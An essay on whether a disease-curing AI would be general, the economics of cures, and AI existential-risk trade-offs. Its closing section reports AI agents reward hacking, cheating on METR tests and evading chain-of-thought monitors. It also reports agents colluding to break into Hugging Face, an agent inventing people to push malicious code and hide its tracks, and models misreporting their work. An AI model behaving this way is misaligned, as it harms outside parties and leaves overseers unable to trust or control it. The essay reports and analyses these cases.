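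He predicts that doctors would then be able to prevent or treat nearly all infectious diseases, prevent most genetic disease and Alzheimer's, and perhaps double the human lifespan to 150 years. He also thinks that cancer deaths and new cases could both fall by 95% or more, and notes in support that the cancer death rate has been falling by about 2% a year. But at that pace, the death rate would fall by 87% in a century and take almost 150 years to fall by 95%, so his figure requires AI to fit more than a century of the present trend into a decade.

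Amodei does not think intelligence can do everything. He names five things that limit what it can achieve:

- Cells, animals and people respond at their own speed.
- Sometimes the necessary data do not exist.
- Some systems are too complex or chaotic to predict.
- Laws, habits and ethical limits constrain what people can do.
- Nothing can break the laws of physics.

Amodei expects intelligence to find ways around many of these limits over time, for example by developing cell experiments that predict human responses more accurately. Because some delays would remain, he predicts a tenfold acceleration and doubts that a century of progress could fit into one year. A commenter under *Dario Amodei — Machines of Loving Grace* objects that he seems to assume AI will stay close to the level of the best humans for years. Amodei answers in a footnote that AI will probably help create better AI, but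 that extra intelligence brings diminishing returns.

Even if Amodei is right, he has argued only that general intelligence would be enough to cure most disease, but Premise 1 requires that it be *necessary*. His best example of AI outperforming people in biology is AlphaFold, which he calls a narrow tool.

His account of CRISPR gives Premise 1 better support. Somebody had to notice that an odd feature of bacteria could be used for something quite different, editing genes. Nobody had set "edit any gene" as a task with a known kind of answer and examples to learn from. If cures for the hardest diseases depend on discoveries like this, a system that finds those cures needs to make connections across a wide range of knowledge. It is less clear that this range has to extend beyond science.

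### Whether intelligence is what medicine lacks

In *How AI Can, and Can't, Cure Cancer*, Javorsky (2026) disputes that a shortage of intelligence is the main obstacle to curing disease. She argues that AI does best when, as in chess, the rules are complete, success is easy to define, feedback is immediate and nothing physical slows it down. In medicine, the rules are incomplete, chance affects the results, and a doctor may wait years to learn whether a treatment worked. People may also disagree about what counts as success. Her father, who had oesophageal cancer, chose radiation therapy alone over a harsher combination of treatments because he cared about the quality of the time he had left.

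Javorsky also argues that progress against many cancers has been slow even as medical knowledge has grown faster. By one estimate, the time medical knowledge takes to double fell from 50 years in the 1950s to 73 days by 2020. Yet five-year survival for oesophageal cancer was about 20% in 2011 and is 21.9% now. She asks why a "country of geniuses" in a data centre would do so much more if more knowledge and more brilliant scientists have done so little.

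This comparison is weaker than it looks. A count of medical publications measures how much people write, but Amodei's claim is about a few unusual insights. Javorsky also says that FDA drug approvals have been flat for decades, but the agency approved nearly twice as many new drugs a year in the late 2010s as in the 2000s. If cancer death rates have fallen by close to 2% a year, research and prevention together have achieved more than her example suggests.

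Javorsky's argument about incentives is harder to answer. She describes American healthcare as a coordination failure in which everybody can see the system getting worse but nobody can fix it alone. Suppose a disease-curing AI identified an old, off-patent drug that slows pancreatic cancer. A trial with 500 patients would be expensive, and any company could then sell the drug, so even with the AI's discovery, no company would have much reason to pay for the trial.

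Some of her proposals don't require general AI. She wants more money for AI tools that predict whether a drug will be toxic, speed up trials or reduce paperwork. She points out that the US National Cancer Institute's 2025 budget was $7.2 billion, about 1.3% of what she expects private investors to spend on building superintelligence in 2026. Part of her argument is that society could get more cures for its money from scientists using many tools than from building superintelligence.

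However, her objections may strengthen Premise 1, because the more obstacles there are besides chemistry, the harder it is to imagine a narrow system that cures disease. A narrow molecule-finder might be enough if curing cancer only took finding the right molecule. But if it also takes collecting new data, negotiating with hospitals and persuading somebody to pay, a system that delivers cures has to be good at all of those things or leave them to people.

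According to Demsas, Piper objects that cancer research offers too few of the checkable tasks that language models do well. If a program takes one minute to test, a computer can get about half a million results to learn from in a year, but a phase 3 trial might take two and a half years to give one. If the drug fails, the trial may not show whether the target, the dose or the choice of patients was wrong.

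This is a good reason to doubt that recent progress in mathematics and programming will carry over to cancer. AI could still make progress on parts of the problem, because a laboratory can check within days whether a molecule binds to a protein. Demsas was cautiously optimistic because she thinks AI is very good at finding patterns, which is a large part of diagnosing and treating cancer.

If Piper is right, a general system that can write excellent software might still be unable to cure cancer. But developers who did build a disease-curing system would have found a way to make it judge well from evidence that is ambiguous and slow to arrive. Managers, judges and generals rely on the same kind of evidence, so Piper's view implies that the system is harder to build but makes Premise 2 more plausible once someone has built it.

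### If discovery took no time

A drug-development timeline helps to separate time spent thinking from time spent waiting. In *How to improve R&D productivity* (2010), Steven Paul and colleagues at the drug company Eli Lilly estimated the usual length of each stage. Their figures start after researchers have chosen a target, so they leave out the years spent working out what drives the disease.

| Stage | Usual time | Time with instant discovery |
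|---|---|---|
| Discovery, from target to candidate drug | 4.5 years | 0 |
| Laboratory and animal testing | 1 year | 1 year |
| Phase 1 | 1.5 years | 1.5 years |
| Phase 2 | 2.5 years | 2.5 years |
| Phase 3 | 2.5 years | 2.5 years |
| Review and launch | 1.5 years | 1.5 years |
| Total | 13.5 years | 9 years |

A system that designed a drug instantly on request would save only a third of the development time. If its first drug failed at the end of phase 2, five years would have passed, and a second drug would take another nine.

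Better drugs could save more than faster discovery does. Paul and colleagues put the chances of success at 54% in phase 1, 34% in phase 2, 70% in phase 3 and 91% at the final review. The overall chance is therefore about 12%, so companies put eight or nine drugs into trials for each one that reaches patients. A system whose drugs always worked would avoid nearly all of these failures. But as the scientist Ruxandra Teslo points out in Transformer, improving the odds that a drug works does not by itself speed up proving that it works.

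Amodei replies that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work. He is right about the number of patients needed to show that a drug works. To show that a drug raises the cure rate from 10% to 20%, a trial typically needs about 200 patients in each group. If the drug raises the rate from 10% to 90%, a handful in each group is enough. But even a very effective drug must be tested on many people to show that it is safe. Doctors must treat about 3,000 people without seeing a particular side effect before they can be reasonably confident that it affects fewer than one person in 1,000.

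He also cites the Covid vaccines, which took about nine months, and thinks a very good drug might take about a year from start to finish. The vaccines were an unusually favourable case because the virus spread so quickly that enough unvaccinated volunteers caught it within months to test the vaccines, and because governments paid for factories before the results came in. A trial of a drug to prevent Alzheimer's would have to wait for untreated people to develop the disease, which could take many years.

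Some of the remaining nine years is intellectual work. In the zasocitinib trials, the main result came 16 weeks after each patient started treatment, while a typical phase 3 trial takes about 130 weeks. Much of the rest goes to designing the trial, signing up hospitals, finding patients, following them for longer and analysing the data. A general system could speed up most of these tasks. The drug company Novo Nordisk already uses Claude to reduce the paperwork for its trials, according to the notes to Demsas's article.

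For other diseases, the length of a trial depends on how long patients' bodies take to show whether a treatment works. Median survival on daraxonrasib was 13.2 months, so no trial could have measured it in three months. A "statistical cure" requires five years of survival, so it takes at least five years to show that a new cancer drug meets that standard. Researchers could look for an early sign in the blood that predicts survival, but they would need data from earlier patients to know that the sign was reliable.

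Some of the remaining work is manual. McCarty notes that cloning a piece of DNA and putting it into cells takes up to a week, and human cells divide only about once a day. Jacob Kimmel, who runs a company that studies ageing, told Transformer that robots still struggle with laboratory biology because it involves many small decisions based on faint signals. A disease-curing system would need people to do this work until robots improve.

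The waiting delays the first cure more than it limits the number of cures. With enough patients and laboratories, 200 drugs for 200 cancers could go through trials at the same time and all finish in about nine years. So Amodei can accept most of the delays and still expect medicine to be transformed within a decade. His timetable becomes doubtful if each cure takes several attempts in a row, or if researchers need the results of one long trial before they can design the next.

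Waiting for test results takes years but no skill, so for Premise 1 it is not evidence of whether the system is narrow or general. Skill is needed before and after each wait, when somebody has to decide what to test, interpret a disappointing result and choose what to try next.

### Who discovered the enzyme?

In September 2026 Anthropic claimed that its AI had done a good deal of this kind of work. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) describes early results from the company's new biology laboratory, where scientists asked Claude to search a huge database of DNA for interesting new examples of reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, 950 AI agents worked for 21 hours, picked out 3,500 of these enzymes and narrowed them down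 to 20. One agent noticed a repeating DNA pattern beside the gene for an unusual enzyme. The pattern resembles the one that led biologists to CRISPR.

Anthropic says that its scientists gave only high-level direction. Within days, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a recent doctoral graduate of the University of Copenhagen, said that his unpublished research described "essentially the same finding". He had used Claude extensively in that research, and The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that his team had been sharing its work with the model.

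How much the episode shows about Claude's ability depends on whether the version that made the search had been exposed to any of the team's work, perhaps through training data. If it had, Claude may have partly repeated that work. If not, Claude found in a day something that specialists had also thought worth studying, which would be impressive even though they were first. Outsiders can't easily tell which happened, because only Anthropic can inspect its training data in full.

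Either way, the discovery is a long way from a cure. Anthropic has not worked out what the enzyme system does, and the research has not appeared in a peer-reviewed journal. Aaron Engelhart, a biologist at the University of Minnesota who was not involved, called the results "very interesting" but preliminary, and said they do not demonstrate gene editing. The work comes before step one on the seven-step list because nobody has yet connected the enzyme to a disease.

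If all 950 agents ran for the full 21 hours, they used about 20,000 hours between them, or roughly ten years of full-time work for one person. Anthropic says this kind of analysis can take an experienced scientist weeks to months. So Claude's advantage probably came from running many copies at once rather than from each copy working faster than a scientist.

The dispute is still some evidence for Premise 2, because Anthropic searched for enzymes with Claude, a general language model that also writes software, rather than building a special program. It is weaker evidence that one system can do the research alone, because people chose the subject and built the laboratory, and Anthropic describes its method as agents working with humans at every step.

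### From any disease to any intellectual work

Whether Premise 1 is true depends on how much of the work the system does. If it runs the whole project, from the first idea to the application for approval, it needs nearly the full range of research skills almost by definition. It could be a collection of specialised programs, as Drexler imagines, but some part of it would have to do the planning that scientists do now.

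A narrow system is easier to imagine if it only prints a recipe. The most plausible version would be an accurate simulation of the human body. Someone could type in "pancreatic cancer", and the program would try billions of molecules on simulated patients until it found one that worked. It would not be able to do unrelated work, such as contract law. Unlike the sealed box with its finished list of cures, this simulation is a goal scientists are working toward, starting with a single cell. McCarty says that more than a hundred of them are working on such models.

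Simulations of biology have a long way to go. According to McCarty, biologists often cannot predict whether a plant gene will produce a working protein in a bacterium without trying it. When researchers deleted one important gene in mice, about 40% died as newborns and the rest appeared entirely normal. An accurate simulation would need measurements that nobody has made, some of which require instruments that nobody has invented. General intelligence, whether human or artificial, would probably have to do that work first, but the finished program could still be narrow. The program would also be limited to diseases that a recipe can treat, and some requests would call for surgery or a new medical device. So Premise 1 is probably true of any disease-curing system built in the next few decades.

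Premise 2 is also probable but slightly too strong. A system that could do all the research behind a new cure would be able to read difficult material, write software, judge doubtful evidence, plan for years ahead and explain itself to regulators. These skills would cover much of the work of engineers, analysts, lawyers and managers. They would not guarantee that it could write a good novel or handle a family dispute tactfully. A person who can cure cancer usually cannot practise law either, but could learn to in a few years. A system that lacked this ability to learn could be brilliant at biology and poor at everything else, especially if its developers had trained it mostly on biology.

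Developers have a practical reason not to train a model for biology alone. Their most capable research systems are currently general language models, and a biology-only model would lack much of what makes these useful. If general models remain the most capable, the first system that cures diseases will probably be good at most intellectual work because of how developers built it, even if curing disease does not require it.

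## What the cures alone would do to the economy

Suppose the system only delivers cures, either because it can do nothing else or because its owners use it only for medicine. The cures would be worth an enormous amount to the people who received them, but GDP would not include most of that value.

### What a year of life is worth

Economists estimate the value of longer life, like the value of avoiding a death, from the choices people make about risk. Suppose workers will accept an extra one-in-10,000 chance of dying each year for an extra $500 in annual pay. Among 10,000 such workers, one more would die each year on average, and together they would receive an extra $5 million. Economists call this sum the value of a statistical life, though it is not the amount anyone would accept in exchange for certain death.

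In *The Value of Health and Longevity*, Murphy and Topel (2006) start from a value of $6.3 million for a statistical life and work out what one year is worth at each age. In their example, a 50-year-old man's time is worth $30 an hour, so his 4,000 hours of work and leisure a year are worth $120,000. He also gets more enjoyment from what he consumes than it costs him, and they put this surplus at about $253,000, which brings the value of the year to $373,000. The surplus is the least certain part. Under other assumptions they consider, the year is worth between $169,000 and $731,000.

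Adding up such values for all Americans, they estimate that a permanent 1% fall in cancer deaths would be worth nearly $500 billion, and a cure about $50 trillion. That was about four times US GDP at the time, but it is a lump sum that covers present and future generations. At the 3.5% rate they use to discount future births, it equals about $1.75 trillion a year.

These estimates understate the gains by leaving out people in other countries and any improvement in patients' health while they are alive, but overstate them by leaving out the cost of the treatments. That cost can be large. Murphy and Topel value the fall in American death rates between 1970 and 2000 at $95 trillion, but find that the rise in medical spending offset 36% of it. For women in the 1990s, spending rose by more than the extra years were worth at every age except birth.

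Slowing ageing could be worth even more than curing cancer. *The economic value of targeting aging* (Scott, Ellison and Sinclair, 2021) uses a similar method with a higher value of a statistical life, $11.5 million. It estimates that slowing ageing enough to add one year to American life expectancy would be worth $37.6 trillion, including $29.7 trillion for people already alive. Ten extra years would be worth $366.8 trillion, equivalent to about a third of GDP every year at a 2% interest rate.

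The value is so high partly because slower ageing makes people healthier as well as longer-lived. At 60, an extra year of life in declining health is worth up to about $286,000 in their model, while an extra year of good health within the same lifespan is worth up to about $571,000. Slower ageing also delays many diseases at once. A person cured of cancer may soon die of heart disease, so eliminating cancer would add only about 2.2 years to the average lifespan, according to a projection cited in *Extracellular Matrix Dynamics as an Emerging yet Understudied Hallmark of Aging*. Each cure is therefore more valuable if the others exist too, and a system that could cure any disease would be worth more than the sum of its cures valued separately.

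### Why most of this is not in GDP

GDP measures the goods and services an economy produces. If a retired teacher lives five years longer, GDP includes her groceries and dentist visits, but not her afternoons with her grandchildren or the value to her of being alive. Most of the value in these estimates comes from things GDP leaves out.

Murphy and Topel calculate how much the value of longer life would add to American GDP if national accounts included it. In the 1960s, GDP averaged about $20,000 per person a year, and falling death rates would have added about $2,400. In the 1970s, a decade with a poor economic reputation, they would have added nearly $13,000 to a GDP of about $25,000.

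A cure can even reduce measured spending. If a $1,000 pill replaced $100,000 worth of chemotherapy, the hospital's sales would fall although its patients were much better off. GDP would recover as the nurses found other work and people spent the money elsewhere, but the national accounts would still omit the patients' gain.

So a value of $367 trillion doesn't mean the economy would produce $367 trillion more. A report by Silver Linings Bio, which argues for more research on ageing, estimates the effect on production itself. According to Fitt Insider (2026), the report finds that slowing ageing by one year could add $408 billion a year to US GDP. That is a little over 1% of GDP, which is a lot of money but far from enough to transform the economy.

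### Work, health care, pensions and population

The clearest gain in GDP would come from people who are now too ill to work. The article *The longevity dividend* reports that long-term illness keeps more than 2.6 million working-age people in the United Kingdom out of the labour market, at a cost of about £150 billion a year. *The Longevity Dividend* (Scott and Piot, 2025) adds that a Briton diagnosed with cardiovascular disease at 50 is 11 times more likely to leave employment.

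British evidence suggests that 20% fewer cases of six major chronic diseases would raise GDP by 1% within five years and 1.5% within ten, mostly through workers aged 50 to 64. If the effect grew in proportion, eliminating all six diseases would raise GDP by about 7.5% over ten years. This would add around 0.7 percentage points to annual growth for a decade, after which the extra growth would stop because there would be no more cases to cure. Even if the estimate were several times too low, this would be far from explosive growth.

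Health spending has more room to fall, since Americans spend about 18% of GDP on it, but the savings from any one cure would be modest. *Transcriptomic reprogramming for neuronal age reversal* cites $200 billion for cancer care in 2020, slightly less than 1% of that year's GDP. Even a free cure would not save all of this permanently, because the survivors would later need treatment for something else.

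People cured of cancer would also draw pensions for longer. An American who reaches 65 can expect to live about 20 more years. If a cancer cure added 2.2 years, all in retirement, each pension would cost about 11% more. Social Security, the US public pension, costs about 5% of GDP, so spending on it would rise by roughly half a percent of GDP. That would offset a good part of the saving on cancer care.

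Longer working lives would help the economy, but better health alone may not lead people to work longer. According to Scott and Piot, nearly 90% of Europeans in their late forties are in the labour force, but by their early sixties fewer than half are. Scott and Piot recommend retraining, flexible hours and less physically demanding jobs, because raising the pension age helps public finances but does little to keep people in work.

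Cures would increase the population, though not by much in rich countries. Cancer kills about 600,000 Americans a year, or 0.18% of the population, and most of them are past retirement age. In a Dispatch article, the demographer Ronald Lee says that slower population growth reduces GDP growth almost one for one, but that income per person is a better guide to well-being. Curing cancer would therefore raise total GDP a little but might lower income per person.

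Studies of ageing populations suggest that this fall could be significant. The Pension Research Council's *Will the Silver Dividend Provide a Silver Lining* finds that, across 166 countries from 1960 to 2019, each percentage-point rise in the share of older people was associated with about 0.23 percentage points less annual growth in GDP per person. But populations have aged largely because people had fewer children, whereas cures would make old people healthier as well as more numerous. *Population Aging and Economic Growth* concludes that better health could offset much of the slowdown by allowing older people to work longer.

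### Whether past cures made countries richer

The nearest thing to an experiment happened in the 1940s and 1950s, when penicillin, new vaccines, tuberculosis drugs and the insecticide DDT spread around the world within a few years, and life expectancy in poor countries rose rapidly. Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson used this episode in *Disease and Development* (2007) to study whether better health raises income.

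Comparing healthy countries with unhealthy ones can't isolate the effect of health on income, because income also improves health. Acemoglu and Johnson therefore looked at how many people in each country were dying of 15 diseases in 1940, before the new treatments arrived. Countries with more of these deaths stood to gain more from the treatments. Because the treatments mostly came from abroad, this predicted gain did not depend on how well a country's own economy did afterwards.

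"Disease and Development" (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2007) found that a 1% rise in life expectancy increased the population by about 1.7% to 2% but total GDP by much less, and found no evidence that income per person rose. The likely reason is that more people had to share the same land and machines. In a standard model where labour receives two-thirds of income, if the population grows by 20% while land and machines stay the same, output rises by about 13%, so income per person falls by about 6%.

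David Bloom, David Canning and Günther Fink disputed the result in *Disease and Development Revisited* (2014). The countries with the most to gain were also the sickest in 1940. Sick children often become less productive adults, so these countries might have grown slowly for decades whatever happened to health after 1940. When Bloom and his colleagues accounted for each country's initial life expectancy, the apparent harm to income disappeared.

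Acemoglu and Johnson replied that year, using data going back to 1900 to allow for the delayed effects of earlier ill health. They still found no evidence that longer life had raised income per person. The disagreement is hard to settle because a country's health in 1940 and its later improvement are so closely related that the data can hardly separate their effects. The safest conclusion is that the cures did not make countries much richer within a few decades, though they may not have made them poorer either.

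The treatments of the 1940s are also only a rough guide to what a disease-curing system would do. They saved many infants and children, who needed schools and later had children of their own. In a rich country today, new cures would mostly save people over 50. The comparison is closer for a country where malaria and tuberculosis still kill many young people. A larger population there could again delay the rise in income.

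### A cure that many patients never receive

All these estimates make the large assumption that patients get the cures. Modern drugs for hepatitis C, a virus that slowly destroys the liver, cure only about 32% of patients because two-thirds do not get proper treatment, according to figures in the notes to Demsas's article.

Price was one obstacle to treatment. When the hepatitis C drug sofosbuvir reached the US market in 2013, a 12-week course cost $84,000. Treating the roughly 3 million infected Americans at that price would have cost about $250 billion. Many state health programmes limited treatment to people with serious liver damage, and some refused it to people who used drugs or alcohol.

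Cheaper drugs have not solved the problem, because the infection can cause no symptoms for decades. The World Health Organization estimated in 2024 that about 50 million people were living with hepatitis C, and that only 36% of infected people had been diagnosed by the end of 2022. A better drug would not help people who don't know they are infected. Cancer can also go undetected, and around a quarter of American adults in 2021 were behind on recommended screening for breast, cervical or bowel cancer.

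Egypt managed much better. It had one of the highest hepatitis C infection rates in the world, and from 2018 its government tested nearly 50 million people in about seven months and offered free treatment with cheap, locally made drugs. Countries can therefore deliver a cure well, but Egypt needed money, staff and a determined government as well as a good drug. A general AI might help to plan such a campaign, but one that only supplied cures would leave the whole campaign to people.

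### How much risk longer life would justify

Whether cures raise GDP is a different question from whether they are worth a risk of extinction. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asks how much existential risk people should accept in return for AI's possible benefits. In his simplest model, AI raises consumption by 10% a year, and each year of using it carries a small chance that everyone dies.

Jones values a year of life at about $250,000, roughly six times what the average American consumes in a year. If the yearly risk from AI is 1%, the expected loss is 1% of six years' consumption, or 6% of one year's. That is less than the 10% gain, so using AI is worthwhile. If the risk is 2%, the expected loss is 12%, and people should stop using it at once. Jones says he made up these risks to illustrate the trade-off.

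People should also stop using the AI eventually if the risk is 1% a year, because life becomes more valuable as they get richer. How soon depends on how quickly extra income loses its value. Under one common assumption, they should continue for 40 years, until consumption has risen 55-fold, and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. If extra income loses its value somewhat faster, they should stop after four and a half years, with a total risk of 4%.

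His second model adds longer life. It compares never using AI with taking a single gamble, in which either everybody dies at once or the benefits arrive. In the clearest example, each person's well-being in a year is 7 − 1/*c*, where *c* is consumption. Today *c* is 1, so well-being is 6, and no amount of consumption can raise it above 7. The model adds up well-being over all future years, giving later years less weight. AI is worth using if total well-being with it, multiplied by the chance of survival, is greater than total well-being without it.

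| What happens if humanity survives | Total well-being | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|---|
| No AI: 2% growth, 100-year lives | 325 | none taken |
| 10% growth, 100-year lives | 342 | 4.9% |
| Infinite consumption, 100-year lives | 350 | 7.1% |
| 2% growth, 200-year lives | 438 | 26% |
| 10% growth, 200-year lives | 458 | 29.0% |

The row with 2% growth and 200-year lives most closely matches a system that only delivers cures. Jones did not publish this case, but it follows from his formula. Doubling lifespan makes a far larger risk acceptable than infinite wealth does, because money can raise each year's well-being by at most a sixth, while longer life adds years.

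In the model, a cure for cancer would justify far less than a one-in-four chance of extinction, because curing one disease could not raise life expectancy to anywhere near 200 years. If the cure added 2.2 years to the model's 100-year lives and growth stayed at 2%, the highest acceptable risk would be about 1%. The model assumes that everyone has the same chance of dying each year, whatever their age, and it does not estimate how dangerous AI is.

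The main objection is that the calculation heavily discounts future generations. In the version without AI, the well-being of everybody alive a century from now counts about 14% as much as that of everybody alive today, and after 500 years it counts for almost nothing. In the model, a 10% chance of human extinction is also no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Many people think the risk of extinction is much worse, because extinction would also prevent later generations from existing.

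When Jones discounts the future less, the acceptable risk of extinction falls towards zero if AI brings only wealth, even infinite wealth. But if AI also doubles lifespans, the acceptable risk can rise above 90%, because future people would live longer too. This result depends on the birth rate staying the same, so that a lower death rate makes the population grow faster forever. In a simpler example with a fixed number of births each year, doubling lifespans doubles the population and justifies a risk of up to 50%. If the world could support only a fixed number of people at once, longer lives would mean fewer births, and the total amount of life would stay the same. Someone who gave every generation equal weight would then have little reason to accept any risk of extinction for longer lives.

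Some people object to giving future generations equal weight because there could be so many future people that anyone alive today would hardly count. Even they might prefer to wait if waiting made the system safer. In Jones's gamble, the only options are AI now and no AI ever, though he notes that investing in safety first may be better. In an extension of Jones's model, also called *The AI Dilemma*, Tom Houlden finds that a pause is best under some assumptions, according to a correction he published in August 2025. A ten-year pause would do future generations very little harm, but most people who now have advanced pancreatic cancer would die before it ended.

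## Whether present AI systems do what they are asked

The first disease-curing system will probably be a general language model, trained much like the models of 2026. Those models carry out most everyday requests roughly as people intend. But in tests during the summer of 2026, some of them cheated, broke into another company's computers and tried to trick strangers, though nobody had asked them to.

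### How training can reward the wrong thing

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. At this stage it doesn't reliably answer questions, because in ordinary text one question often follows another. Developers therefore train it on examples of requests paired with good replies. They also have people or other AI models compare its replies, and they adjust it to produce more of the preferred kind. After this training, it will usually summarize a medical paper when asked.

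Judging every step this way is impractical for long tasks such as repairing a large program. Developers instead let the model make many attempts, use a program to check the results, and reinforce whatever the model did in the attempts that passed. But the model can pass the check without doing what the developers want, and training then reinforces that behavior too. Researchers call this reward hacking, and the simulated hand that only appeared to grasp a ball is an early example.

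Even rare cheating can spread quickly during training. Suppose honest work passes the check 10% of the time, cheating passes 60% of the time, and the model cheats in 1% of its attempts. Out of 1,000 attempts, 99 honest ones and 6 dishonest ones pass, so cheating makes up almost 6% of the attempts that training reinforces. If the model's cheating rate rises to match that share after each round, the share reaches about 27% in the next round and 93% two rounds later. If a task has no honest solution, all the attempts that pass involve cheating.

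Developers try to find and remove these loopholes, but they miss some. In its technical report on the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI describes an agent that had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. The agent got access to the original and copied it, and training rewarded the copy. Another agent had to publish a post with a particular timestamp on a practice website, but the site offered no way to set the time. The agent took control of the computer it was working on, changed the time and earned its reward.

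OpenAI adds that most of the cheating it found was milder, such as looking up answers on public websites. It also says that cheating is hard to separate from useful shortcuts, because a clever shortcut is sometimes what the user wants. For example, a system might take a shortcut to a treatment by noticing that an existing drug would work for a second disease.

### Obedience in everyday work

Some of the best recent evidence of obedience comes from OpenAI's own tests of GPT-6 Astra, a model it released on 3 September 2026. According to the company's *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 tasks of the kind its staff give to Codex, its programming agent. Astra's actions drew roughly half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as those of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In other tests, Astra was better at staying within the limits of its task and significantly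 less likely to lose data or make unauthorised transactions.

The overview gives the ratio of Sol's flags to Astra's but not the number of flags, which matters a great deal. If Sol drew one flag per 1,000 tasks, Astra drew about one per 2,000. A hospital that gave Astra 1,000 tasks a day would then see a serious violation about every two days. If the rate were a hundred times lower, the hospital would see about two a year.

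Fewer flags could also mean that a model hides more. OpenAI's monitors read a model's chain of thought, the working notes it writes before it acts. OpenAI found that Astra has more control over these notes than Sol does and is less likely to put incriminating information in them. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. This makes the drop in flags harder to interpret, though nothing suggests that it explains the drop.

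OpenAI rates Astra as better aligned than Sol, but also as its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyberattack ability. These ratings are compatible because the alignment rating is about how often the model does something unwanted, while the cyberattack rating is about how much damage it could do. If violations become half as common but ten times as harmful, the expected harm is five times as large.

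### A test that cheating made unusable

METR, the group that tracks how long a task AI can complete, gave GPT-5.6 Sol more than 100 programming tasks that take people from a few minutes to a whole day (Transformer, *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*). In June, METR (2026) reported that it had detected a higher rate of cheating in Sol than in any public model it had tested with the same software.

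METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a fault in the test or uses a method that the task rules out. In one case, Sol extracted hidden code that revealed the expected answer. If METR treats cheating as failure, as it normally does, Sol can complete half of tasks about 11.3 hours long. If it treats cheating as success, the figure is over 270 hours. If it discards the attempts that involved cheating, the estimate is 71 hours, with a plausible range of 13 to 11,400 hours. METR does not regard any of these figures as a robust measurement.

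The same problem could arise with cures. A laboratory that judged a system by how many of its compounds passed a screening test would not know whether the system had designed good compounds or cheated on the test. According to R&D World, OpenAI's own documentation for GPT-5.6 mentions "fabricating research results". A clinical trial would eventually expose a worthless drug, but only after patients had taken it.

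### The break-in at Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym. In each of its 898 tasks, an agent must attack a practice program by using one particular flaw. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. It meant to keep the agents off the open internet, but they got onto it anyway. On 20 July, OpenAI concluded that its agents were probably responsible for the break-in.

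Two METR researchers and one from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research then spent six days at OpenAI. They report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to work separately, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not plan to release, and the rest ran on Sol.

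OpenAI had started at least tens of thousands of agents. If there were 20,000, about 6% used the message board and 3.5% took part in the attack. But of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined in. Agents that had found the others were therefore much more likely to attack than agents working alone.

The instructions clearly allowed only the specified flaw. The agents recognised in their own notes that the attack was out of scope and unethical, and went ahead. Wijk and colleagues had an AI model sort the motives of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. It found that 97 wanted information about the program that would score them or access to it, 89 were looking for solutions or records of earlier attempts, 66 had a broader interest in credentials or shared infrastructure, 44 were exploring opportunistically, and 21 wanted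 to help other agents. (An agent could have several motives, and the researchers did not have time to check the sorting carefully.)

Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task without solving it. They held these answers back because they believed the scorer would read the record of their work and reject an answer they had obtained improperly. OpenAI had not set up the check they were trying to get around, so the agents could have got a perfect score without involving Hugging Face.

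Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several chances OpenAI had to notice the problem earlier. On 8 May, an agent with a spreadsheet task could not open the files it needed and tried to break through to the internet. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to agents using the same improvised channel during an ExploitGym run, but the on-call staff decided the run did not need to stop.

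### Fake identities at the UK's AI Security Institute

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found similar behaviour in its own tests that month. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a hacking challenge that the institute ran 122 times with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. AISI discovered this on 28 July and ended all the runs within an hour of the first alert.

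| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It invented several people and used them to pressure the maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no evidence that anyone was harmed.

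On these figures, Mythos 5 misbehaved in 21% of its runs, but this rate is unreliable. A single agent took most of the actions in one long sequence, and it left accounts and instructions that later agents found and used. AISI had also allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters. AISI is unsure how far the agent realised that the people it was deceiving were real.

AISI later tested GPT-6 Astra in simulations, without OpenAI's standard safeguards. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that Astra completed an unsanctioned attack of this kind in 29.2% of runs. Sol did so in 6.3% of runs, and the older GPT-5.5, which had fewer tests, in none. In some runs Astra continued even though its instructions prohibited anything not on a list. It sometimes noted that an action was out of scope and took it anyway, reasoning that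 it was harmless or not explicitly forbidden.

This result seems to contradict OpenAI's finding that Astra behaves better than Sol, but both could be right. OpenAI simulated ordinary programming work, while AISI set hacking challenges. AISI's figures also count only completed attacks, so they depend on skill as well as willingness. If both models had attempted an attack in 30% of runs, and Astra nearly always succeeded while Sol failed four times out of five, AISI's results would look much the same. Astra may also have realised it was in a simulation. That would make its behaviour less alarming, though it would still have broken its instructions.

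### The model that OpenAI did not release

OpenAI planned to release an improved model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October 2026, but said on 28 September that it would not. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorised scope or on telling users what work it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). In tests, it sometimes carried on without asking permission and gave inaccurate accounts of its actions. The press reports give no rates, so we can't tell how much worse it was than its predecessor.

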